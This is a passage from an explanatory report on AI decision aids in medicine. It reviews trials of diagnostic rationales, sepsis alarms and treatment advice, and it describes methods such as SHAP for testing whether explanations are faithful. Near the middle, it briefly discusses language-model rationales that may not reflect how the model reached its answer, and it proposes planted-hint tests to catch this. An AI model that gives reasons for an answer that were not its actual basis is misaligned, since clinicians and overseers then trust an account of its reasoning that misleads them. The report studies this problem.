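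The trial provides no evidence that the text rationale made physicians more accurate than the prediction alone, and it does not rule out that the rationale made them less accurate. The size of the gains also depends on the photographs, which the researchers chose so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. In the model's own test, its accuracy averaged only 48% across the four main diseases, so the AI was much more accurate in the trial than it would be in a clinic.

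### Whether the physicians resisted bad advice

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to the AI's mistakes. The physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever form of support they had. In a companion experiment, lay people followed the AI more readily when it gave a text rationale, whether or not the AI was right.

But the physicians' first diagnoses were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician might mistake a Lyme disease rash for ringworm, then switch to psoriasis because the AI suggested it. Following this bad advice would not change the accuracy score, because both diagnoses are wrong. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's incorrect diagnosis.

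A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives somewhat better support for the idea that expertise protects people. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only on images that the AI had also got right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians (*p* = 0.037). Here too, lack of skill can look like deference, because each participant saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong, and anyone who could not diagnose those images would count as deferential even if they never followed the AI.

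The text rationale did seem to help physicians know when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the text, a significant difference, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. This could be useful because a physician who recognizes that a diagnosis is uncertain can send the patient to a dermatologist. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians thought harder because they were cautious about language models. If so, the benefit might fade as they get used to the tool.

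### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, got a much more favorable result for text. They recruited 101 US radiologists who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients, taken from a New England Journal of Medicine picture quiz. They saw a short description and one or two CT or MRI images of each patient, then typed a diagnosis in their own words.

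A control group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, which the researchers prompted to answer in one of three formats. The first was a short answer with a single diagnosis and little or no reasoning. The second was a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a brief justification. The third was a single diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale, and it averaged three times the length of the short answer.

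One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in her eye socket and many more in her liver. The step-by-step version correctly named a melanoma that had spread from the eye, then went through the findings that pointed to it. The ranked list began with a different cancer, metastatic carcinoma, and left out melanoma.

| Format of the advice | Radiologists | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) |
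|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 15 of 20 patients | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 13 of 20 with its first diagnosis, 16 of 20 with any | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 16 of 20 patients | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists with step-by-step rationales also did 7.2 points better than those with short answers (*p* = 0.040). Adjusting for response time and text length reduced their lead over radiologists without AI from 12.2 points to 4.6, but it remained significant.

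Changing the instructions also changed GPT-4's diagnoses, so these results do not isolate the effect of the explanation. GPT-4 was right about one more patient when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a short answer, and with 20 patients in the trial, each accounts for five percentage points of average accuracy. If 90% of radiologists diagnosed that patient correctly when the AI was right, but only 30% did when it was wrong, correcting the AI's answer would raise the group's average by three points, about two-fifths of the 7.2-point lead, even if nobody read the reasons.

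Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. They used a statistical model to adjust for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and the step-by-step format still performed best. They also looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, and found no significant advantage for the step-by-step format. They point out that this second check leaves out the patients for whom the AI's support made the most difference, but it is still the closest the trial comes to comparing explanations on equal terms. The statistical adjustment is less convincing because GPT-4's mistakes fell on different patients in each format and some mistakes are easier to spot than others, which the model cannot fully account for.

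GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. The radiologists would therefore have done better on average by agreeing with the AI more often. An explanation format could score well by persuading them to agree, without making them any better at judging when the AI was wrong.

### Wrong reasons for the right diagnosis

Spitzer and colleagues believe the step-by-step reasons helped radiologists spot mistakes. To test this, they calculated how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, depending on whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were medically correct.

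| GPT-4's diagnosis | Its explanation | Match with short answer | Match with first diagnosis in ranked list | Match with step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The correctness of the explanation had only a limited effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. In the step-by-step group, they agreed with a right diagnosis slightly more often when the reasons for it were wrong, which suggests they weren't weighing the reasons carefully. In the other two groups, radiologists agreed somewhat less often when the reasons were wrong, so they may not have ignored the explanations entirely.

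Radiologists were also no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis with the step-by-step rationale than with the short answer. They matched GPT-4's mistakes about 30% of the time with either. The rationale seems good at exposing errors only when compared with the ranked list, whose mistaken first choice radiologists repeated in 63% to 80% of cases.

These percentages reflect more than the AI's influence, because a radiologist who reached the same diagnosis independently would also count as having followed the AI. This probably explains much of the agreement when the AI was right. Many radiologists may have recognized the disease and skipped the AI's reasons. That doesn't harm the patient being diagnosed, but it means a hospital can't rely on its radiologists to report faulty reasoning when the diagnosis is correct, and the same reasoning might produce a wrong diagnosis for the next patient.

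The poor result for the ranked list is surprising, since doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses. Grid operators also seem to be well served by a set of options with their consequences. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth. They cite older research in which people shown a diagram of possible faults failed to notice what it left out.

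The list also recommended some diagnoses over others. For the woman with the eye tumor, it labeled metastatic carcinoma the best fit and sarcoidosis the least likely. The trial therefore did not test Miller's evaluative AI, which makes no recommendation. A fairer test for medicine would show the same diagnoses in no particular order, display the findings against each as prominently as those in favor, and remind radiologists that the correct diagnosis may not be on the list.

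The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, even though their accuracy differed from one format to another. A hospital that chose a format by asking its staff would not have learned which one led to better diagnoses.

### Why the two trials seem to disagree

Spitzer's headline result is that AI with an explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI. By the same measure, the text rationale in Xu's trial raised accuracy by even more, although news reports of that trial suggest that physicians are better off without an explanation.

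| | Xu and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text rationale compared with no AI | +17.7 points | +12.2 points |
| Text rationale compared with the AI's answer alone or nearly alone | −8.1 points (−20.7 to +4.4) | +7.2 points (+0.3 to +14.2) |
| Source of the diagnosis | The same image model for every group | GPT-4, with different instructions for each group |
| Source of the text | A second model, told the diagnosis | The same model that made the diagnosis |
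| Participants | Primary care physicians, judging skin diseases | Radiologists, judging scans |

Only the second row bears on the value of an explanation, and there the two trials' averages point in opposite directions. But the confidence intervals overlap, so a true benefit of one to four points would be consistent with both trials. Part of the lead in Spitzer's trial also came from better diagnoses rather than the explanation. The trials therefore disagree much less than the headlines imply.

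Other differences could explain some of it. Xu's text was brief and was written by one model to justify another model's diagnosis, even when that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer's text was long enough to show which findings supposedly led to which conclusions. The radiologists were also working in their own field and could compare each stated finding with the scan, while the primary care physicians were mostly guessing before the AI helped them. A list of reasons may not help much if the reader cannot tell whether the rash has the features described.

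Research on dermatologists is consistent with explanations having a small benefit for experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when the predictions came with explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations closely resembling dermatologists' own raised both confidence and trust. Greater confidence would have been undesirable for the 20 dermatologists whose accuracy fell in the 2025 study.

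Neither trial shows whether a faithful text rationale would help. The rationales in Xu's trial could be faithful only by luck. Those in Spitzer's trial came from the model that made the diagnosis, but that does not guarantee they were faithful. In the published example, GPT-4 named the melanoma in its first sentence and gave its reasons afterward. A language model writes its text in order, so those written reasons cannot have produced the diagnosis, although they may resemble whatever did. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision, in which case they are of little help in verifying its reasoning.

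Both trials also used language models from early 2024. Current models are much more accurate, so the exact percentages are out of date. How doctors respond to a model's reasons may change more slowly. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but it may also write more convincing reasons for them, and doctors who rarely see it fail have less cause to check.

A simple experiment could isolate the effect of an AI's explanation on radiologists. Researchers would give every radiologist the same AI diagnoses, some right and some wrong, and vary only the accompanying text between groups: no reasons, medically correct reasons, or reasons with a planted mistake.

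### Deciding before seeing the AI

When a doctor sees the AI's advice may matter as much as the explanation. In medicine and psychology, "cognitive forcing" refers to measures that make people think for themselves before they settle on an answer. In a decision aid, this usually means that the clinician must enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Several of the airline pilots who tried the diversion app proposed the same thing.

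Xu and colleagues tested this by splitting their participants again. Half diagnosed each photograph on their own, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The other half saw the AI's prediction with the photograph, answered, and reconsidered after the prediction disappeared.

Physicians ended up about equally accurate whether or not they saw the AI first (*p* = 0.572). But seeing it first made more of them defer to it, and the increase was largest with text rationales, at 19 percentage points. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, reports that the researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians.

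However, the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of order and explanation, so each group had only about 19 people, and 19 points corresponds to roughly four physicians. The measure of deference also has the weakness described above. The result justifies further study but is not a reliable estimate of how much the order matters.

It makes sense that deference could rise while average accuracy stayed the same. The AI was right about four times out of five and the physicians alone about one time in nine, so deferring was usually the better choice.

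Another reason for clinicians to decide first is that their initial answers give the hospital a record of when they and the AI disagree, and of who was right. These answers also let the system adapt its explanations. Xu and colleagues suggest a short rationale when the clinician and the AI agree, and more evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting findings, when they disagree. This matches what controllers say they want, but it has the same weakness, because a clinician who makes the same mistake as the AI gets only the short rationale.

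The approach also has drawbacks. It takes time, because the clinician has to commit to an answer and then reconsider it, and a deteriorating patient may not be able to wait. It may also make advice less effective when the AI is right, because doctors can become attached to their own first idea, just as they can to an AI's. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic aids in which suggestions significantly improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterward.

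Early advice may be better for filling gaps in a doctor's knowledge, while late advice may better preserve a second, independent opinion. The timing should depend on whether a gap in knowledge or the loss of that independent opinion would be worse. For a radiologist who is already good at reading the type of scan, independence probably matters more. A primary care physician facing an unfamiliar rash has less independent judgment to protect and more to gain from an early suggestion, but is also less able to recognize a bad one.

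Zewe describes a possible compromise in which the clinician first enters a hypothesis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. This records the clinician's opinion and uses the AI to widen the search instead of naming a single diagnosis. None of the three trials tested this approach.

### Designs meant to slow people down

In the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, clinicians mostly viewed explanations positively. Among the studies that explicitly measured each outcome, 25 of 33 found that explanations were understandable, 24 of 33 found that they increased trust or confidence, and 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered them useful. But only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made people safer when the AI was wrong.

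Two of those six studies found a benefit, and both used designs intended to prevent overreliance. One used a "frictional" design, which deliberately makes it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. In that study, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, a modest but useful gain. The other used contrasting "judicial" explanations, similar to hearing both sides of a court case.

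The other four studies were less encouraging. In one, clinicians went along with the AI on 86% of the cases it had been set up to misclassify. In another, which gave 28 clinicians a breast cancer task, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy. A third found no effect, and the last found that explanations raised confidence in both right and wrong predictions.

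Six studies are too few to show that friction works in general. The review rates most research in this field at high risk of bias, and about two-thirds of the studies it covers involved ten clinicians or fewer. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that an explanation clinicians understand and like will also protect them from the AI's errors. If an explanation is meant to help clinicians catch errors, it has to give them a reason to doubt the AI as well as reasons to agree with it.

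### An explanation in a working emergency department

All three large trials used vignettes. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that followed clinicians' use of an AI with explanations as they made decisions in live clinical work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's predictions with heat maps during their normal shifts. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

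The result is very different from the large effects in the vignette trials. This may be because physicians in an emergency department can talk to the patient, repeat an examination and call a colleague, so a prediction from an image adds less to what they know. Their diagnoses may also have stayed the same because they were too busy to look at the prediction, or because it agreed with them.

The result also does not prove that the physicians were safely resisting the AI. If the model was right in the cases where they disagreed with it, they were under-relying on it, and the heat maps failed to persuade them. A hospital that runs a similar trial should record each physician's diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's output, whether the physician opened the explanation, and what the patient turned out to have. Without knowing what the patient had, the hospital cannot tell whether a physician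 who disagreed with the AI used good judgment or missed a chance to correct a mistake.

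## Explaining an alarm or a treatment suggestion at the bedside

A radiologist can usually judge a scan in one sitting, but ward staff make a series of decisions about a patient whose condition keeps changing. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is among the hardest cases. Doctors have to decide on treatment before they can be sure of the diagnosis, because sepsis can kill within hours, experts often disagree about who has it, and the standard test, a blood culture, takes at least eight hours.

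### Why the alarm comes late

A sepsis alarm uses a model that takes the patient's age, past illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication from the electronic health record and combines them into a risk score. It recalculates the score as new data arrive and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Staff may see a number, a color or a pop-up message.

The record also shows what staff have done. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis, so a model trained on past records can learn to give high scores to patients the doctor is already worried about. This seems to have happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into hospital records software. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when it had just the data from before clinicians suspected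 sepsis, and 53% when it had just the data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had used the Epic model. An emergency doctor said that anyone who relied on it would be "three to four hours behind". When a patient arrives, the doctor can see how ill they look, but the record is nearly empty. The alarm often came after the doctor had entered the diagnosis and begun ordering antibiotics, but hospital policy still required staff to respond.

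A better explanation would not have solved this problem. The Epic software did show how much each factor contributed to the score, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six clinicians knew about it. If the others had found it, and it had correctly listed the blood culture order, they would have learned only that the score reflected their own suspicion.

### Sepsis Watch, an alarm without reasons

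Duke University Hospital in North Carolina chose to give no explanation with its sepsis alarm, Sepsis Watch. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), who helped build the system, describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Every hour, a neural network estimates the chance that each adult in the emergency department will meet a set definition of sepsis within four hours. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches the results on a tablet, which shows a colored card for each patient: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, and black if the patient already meets the definition.

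For a red or black card, the nurse phones the emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs sepsis treatment, the nurse tracks whether each treatment step gets done. Duke's clinicians had asked for this tracking because they thought most failures came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses. The treatment protocol that US hospitals must report on has dozens of steps to complete in six hours.

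A card turns red when the score passes 60%, but only about 20% of the alarms at that threshold were correct, so the score can't be a calibrated probability. Showing a color is probably less misleading than showing the number.

Sendak and colleagues gave explanations a low priority because experts disagree on what sepsis is, its causes are poorly understood, and the treatment is much the same whatever the cause. They also doubted that anyone could reliably explain this kind of network. Staff instead received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on a drug label. It lists the model's purpose and accuracy, a warning against using the model in intensive care without further testing, and a note that the model gives no reasons for high scores.

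The team tried to earn trust in other ways. It tested the model on Duke's past patients, ran it silently for three months, and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. Two of the nurses helped design the system, and the first nurses to use it had one-on-one training.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. The nurses thought the model was accurate and had improved care, partly because the team had shown them results. The doctors, who had heard about the model by email and in meetings and received only the phone calls, trusted it less. One doctor was confident that ordering a blood culture would bring a call an hour later.

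This difference suggests that training and feedback were important, but doesn't prove it. The doctors also had to put up with the interruptions, and they felt they were already good at spotting sepsis. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop the system.

Because the explanation had been left out, nurses could not answer when some doctors asked why a patient was high-risk. The nurses began reading the patient's chart before they phoned, so that they could mention details such as a cough or a test the doctor had already ordered. This gave the doctor an account of the patient that could be checked, but not a faithful explanation of the score, because the nurse didn't know what had raised it. Nurses also sometimes waited for more results to appear in the chart before they felt confident enough to call, which used up some of the time gained by the model's early warning.

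A language model could draft a similar summary from the patient's chart in seconds. The summary should link each finding to its entry in the record so the doctor can check it. The hospital should also label it as a summary of the chart, because a fluent paragraph next to a red card will look like an explanation of why the alarm went off.

### TREWS, an explanation few had time for

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, does explain its sepsis alarms. An alarm appears in the patient's record, where the doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alarm or pause it. The page lists the measurements the model used and puts a star next to the most important. To choose which measurements to star, the program replaces each value in turn with the average for all patients and recalculates the risk. Lactate, a blood marker that often rises in sepsis, gets a star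 if replacing it lowers the calculated risk more than replacing any other value.

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at a community hospital who had used TREWS for at least six months. Few had time for features such as the stars. Most could not say how TREWS differed from the hospital's old rule-based alarm, and some wrongly believed it also checked whether values had crossed fixed limits. They did not think knowing the model's logic for a particular patient would change their decisions.

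The clinicians' trust in TREWS came from seeing it work on their own patients, from colleagues and department heads who recommended it, and from studies of its accuracy. They also valued being able to question the developers and have the alarm adjusted. In response to early feedback, the developers made the alarm wait for a sign of organ dysfunction, which gave staff less warning but let them verify the problem at the bedside.

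| | Sepsis Watch | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds first | A nurse, who phones the doctor | The treating doctor |
| Reasons shown | None | A list of inputs, with stars on the most important |
| Timing | Up to four hours before the patient meets the definition | After a sign of organ dysfunction |
| How often alarms were right | About 20% at the red threshold | 38% of those that staff evaluated |

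The last row doesn't show that TREWS is the better model, because the two systems define and time their alarms differently.

Across five hospitals, staff entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alarms, and for 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues report that staff respond to only 6% to 45% of alarms from most such systems. But TREWS prompts staff to enter an evaluation, so its high response rate does not show that they considered each alarm carefully.

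Patients may have benefited from the alarms. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 hospital encounters, in which the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alarm within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, reports that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner with TREWS. However, staff decided which alarms to answer quickly, and they may have done so when the case was clearest or the ward was quiet, which could account for some of the difference in death rates.

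Neither hospital compared its alarm with and without an explanation, and the main accounts of both systems come from people who helped develop them. Still, staff at both hospitals accepted the alarm without understanding how it worked. Both alarms replaced or followed one that staff disliked. An earlier warning at Duke had popped up more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff canceled 86% of the notifications. Staff may accept a new alarm without an explanation if it interrupts them less and is right more often.

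### Suggesting the next test

The clinicians who complained to Zhang and colleagues about the Epic model wanted help earlier, while they were still deciding which tests to order. The researchers built a prototype, SepsisLab, that predicts a patient's risk over the next four hours and suggests the tests that would make the prediction more certain.

When a patient arrives, most laboratory results are missing. SepsisLab fills them in many times with randomly drawn plausible values and calculates the sepsis risk each time. The standard deviation of these risks, *U*, shows how much the prediction depends on the missing results.

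The program then considers each missing test *i*. It imagines *K* = 500 possible results, fills the other gaps at random as before, and finds the remaining uncertainty for each result, *U*ᵢ,ₖ. The average of these is the uncertainty that the doctor can expect after doing the test:

*U*ᵢ = (1/*K*) Σₖ *U*ᵢ,ₖ

SepsisLab first lists the test with the largest reduction in uncertainty, *U* − *U*ᵢ. Suppose the uncertainty is now 12 percentage points and would fall to 5 with a lactate result or to 9 with a white blood cell count. Lactate is listed first because its reduction of 7 points is larger. The doctor can select it to see how much the range around the forecast would probably narrow.

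Zhang and colleagues tested the method on past intensive-care records. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. With every laboratory result hidden, the figure was 79%. It rose to 89% when the method selected 9.6% of the results to reveal, compared with 90% when all the results were available.

The same six clinicians tried the prototype for about half an hour each, and all of them liked the suggestions. Their approval is weak evidence, because their own complaints had shaped the design and nobody measured whether they ordered better tests. One doctor responded to the suggestions with "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". Doctors could end up relying too much on the model to choose tests instead of to make the diagnosis. The formula also ignores a test's cost, the time it takes, the discomfort it causes and whether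 the result would change the treatment. If a doctor is going to give antibiotics anyway, a test that makes the model more certain may not help the patient.

But a suggested test, unlike an explanation of a risk score, produces a new fact about the patient, which the doctor can use even if the model is wrong.

### Negotiating with treatment advice

Doctors treating sepsis have to choose how much fluid to give through a drip and whether to add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Even experts disagree about the best doses. Komorowski and colleagues' AI Clinician model tries to learn them from data on past patients. It sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor it estimates will do most to prevent deaths over the following days.

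Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians, 15 of them senior doctors. Each clinician worked through four patient cases while thinking aloud. They had no AI for the first case and a plain recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a feature-attribution chart, and for the fourth, a chart of five alternative treatments showing the model's score for each and how often past clinicians had chosen it. The researchers picked moments when the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

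Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they didn't see its suggestion. But they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with feature attribution than with text alone, and said it increased their confidence more. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity might explain some of the higher ratings.

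Their comments revealed four ways of using the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice completely or not at all, depending on how sure they were |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

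A typical negotiator agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Seniority did not predict the pattern, and both clinicians who always accepted something were senior doctors.

The feature-attribution chart had a flaw that may have limited its effect. It looked like an explanation of the suggested treatment, but it came from a separate model and explained only why the AI had placed the patient in a particular state, not why the AI preferred one treatment for patients in that state. One doctor asked why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the advice. The chart didn't cover that, even if it was right about the state.

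The chart of alternatives gave people more to negotiate with, and several found the comparison persuasive. But one doctor took a higher score to mean that patients had done better, and said, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that." The score was the model's estimate from old records, not the result of a trial. Such a chart should state where its scores come from.

Eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. When a doctor disagrees with the AI's fluid dose, suggesting one of these checks may be more useful than a longer argument for that dose.

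### Whether the reasons change the dose

Sivaraman and colleagues' study was too small to measure the effect of explanations precisely. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor, Komorowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor on a computer for 16 patients. For some patients, the doctors had no help. For others, they saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with the importance of each input.

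| What the doctors saw | Average difference in fluid from doctors with no help, ml per hour | Average difference in vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation made no clear difference. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about two out of five, and some said the highlighted inputs made no physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely.

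An explanation that leaves the average dose unchanged could still be valuable if it helped doctors resist bad advice. The experiment could not test this because nobody had marked any of the advice as right or wrong. The same group therefore built a simulated intensive-care room, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse, where 38 doctors each saw six patients (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). The researchers invented the "AI", which gave safe advice for four patients and recommended dangerously high or low doses for the other two. Each recommendation came with four explanations, including similar training cases and the predicted effect on mortality.

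The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. They would not have stopped about 13 of the 76, even though the researchers had made the errors extreme. The paper's headline figure of 92% also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which may indicate underreliance.

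Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analyzed where the doctors looked, using data from the 19 whose eye-tracking glasses worked. These doctors looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant in this small group. They also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice.

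Perhaps they didn't need to, because a wildly wrong dose is obvious to an intensive-care doctor. Explanations might be more useful for subtler errors, which the simulation did not include. Every doctor saw the explanations, so the study can't show how many more errors doctors would have missed without them.

Persuasion could come from a colleague as well as from the screen. For one of the unsafe recommendations, the "nurse" tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted advice they had been about to reject.

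### Reasons or proof

Sendak and colleagues argue that a hospital can build trust in an alarm by proving that it works, without explaining how. Doctors already act on laboratory tests they could not explain in detail, because they know how accurate the tests are and regulators make sure the tests are reliable. Doctors also treat many illnesses whose causes are unknown. Clinicians may also prefer to focus on patients rather than on a model.

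Clinicians in the other studies mostly agreed. Several who tried the AI Clinician said they would use published evidence to decide whether to trust it, before seeing its advice about any patient. Some wanted a randomized trial. One senior doctor, though, would have been convinced by evidence that the AI matched their own decisions 95% of the time. Such an AI would be convenient, but it would also repeat the doctor's mistakes.

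The comparison with laboratory tests has a weakness, because a lactate test measures the same substance in every hospital, while a sepsis model also depends on which tests local staff order and how they record the results. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to use an earlier Johns Hopkins score in a new setting, where differences in the patients, the available data and the definition of the outcome caused problems. In its fact sheet, Duke tells other hospitals to test Sepsis Watch on their own patients first.

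Validation can also measure the wrong thing, as it did with the Epic model's 87%. A faithful explanation might have shown engineers that the model was relying on doctors' orders. But a stricter validation, using only data from before doctors became suspicious, exposed the weakness without an explanation. A hospital choosing a sepsis alarm should ask for the result of that stricter validation first.

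Even if an alarm is well validated and right 38% of the time, the doctor still has to work out whether it is right about this patient. Seeing the patient's recent findings, and when each was recorded, would help, even without an account of the model's reasoning. Rahman and colleagues interviewed Australian clinicians, some of whom thought explanations were more useful for complicated diagnoses than for managing beds, and more useful for junior staff who were still learning. An explanation that juniors learn from has to be medically correct as well as faithful to the model's reasoning, or they may pick up the model's mistakes.

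Proof is much harder to get for treatment advice. Old records show how patients fared on the doses their doctors chose, but not how the same patients would have fared on the doses the AI recommended. Sivaraman and colleagues describe a circular problem in which clinicians won't follow the advice until a trial supports it, and a trial can't fairly test advice that clinicians don't follow. A trial would also need to record the dose and time of each drug, because clinicians sometimes negotiate with the advice. A doctor who gives the recommended fluid now and the vasopressor two hours later has neither accepted nor rejected it.

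## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

When the sepsis alarm TREWS puts a star next to a patient's lactate, the doctor can look up the lactate result but can't tell whether it raised the risk score. Pilots and grid operators can't test such explanations during a shift either, so engineers have to test them before anyone uses the decision aid. The right test depends on the form of the explanation.

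| Explanation | Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Change or hide an input that supposedly mattered, then run the model again | The output hardly moves, or it moves more when an unlisted input changes |
| Heat map | Replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and redraw the map | The map looks much the same |
| Surrogate, a simple model that stands in for a complex one | Run both models on the same realistic cases | They often give different outputs |
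| Text rationale | Plant a hint that changes the model's answer | The rationale doesn't mention the hint |

A failure is good evidence against an explanation, but a pass rules out only one kind of fault.

### What a feature attribution measures

A feature attribution method needs a model *f*, the case *x* to explain, and a baseline *μ*, which is usually a set of past cases for comparison. It returns one number *φ*ᵢ for each input *i*. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method complete if these numbers add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the baseline:

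Σᵢ *φ*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over *μ*

They call it linear if, whenever a model simply adds up a separate term for each input, each input's number depends only on its own term. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, is both. It is based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP imagines revealing the inputs to the model one at a time, records how much each one moves the output, and averages over every possible order. With *n* inputs, the formula is

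*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output given only those inputs.

The hypothetical 74-year-old from the start had scores of +0.30 for swollen ankles, +0.12 for a normal temperature and −0.08 for smoking. Those scores could have come from these outputs:

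| What the model knows | Probability of heart failure |
|---|---|
| Nothing about this patient | 47% |
| Swollen ankles | 71% |
| Normal temperature | 53% |
| Swollen ankles and normal temperature | 89% |
| Both of these and smoking | 81% |

Suppose smoking lowers the output by 8 points whichever inputs come before it. Its score is then −8 points, and only the order of the other two inputs matters. If the ankles come first, they add 24 points (from 47 to 71) and the temperature adds 18 (from 71 to 89). If the temperature comes first, it adds 6 points (from 47 to 53) and the ankles add 36 (from 53 to 89). The averages are (24 + 36)/2 = 30 for the ankles and (18 + 6)/2 = 12 for the temperature. The three scores add up to 34 points, the difference between 81% and 47%.

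The swollen ankles' score of +30 is an average over situations in which the model has more or less information about the patient, and the doctor is in only one of those situations. The score therefore doesn't mean that the output would fall by 30 points without the swollen ankles. Given only the temperature and the smoking, the model would output 45%, a fall of 36 points.

### Changing the inputs

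The most direct test treats the explanation as a prediction about the model and checks it:

1. Turn the explanation into a claim about the output, such as "a lower lactate would have given a lower risk".
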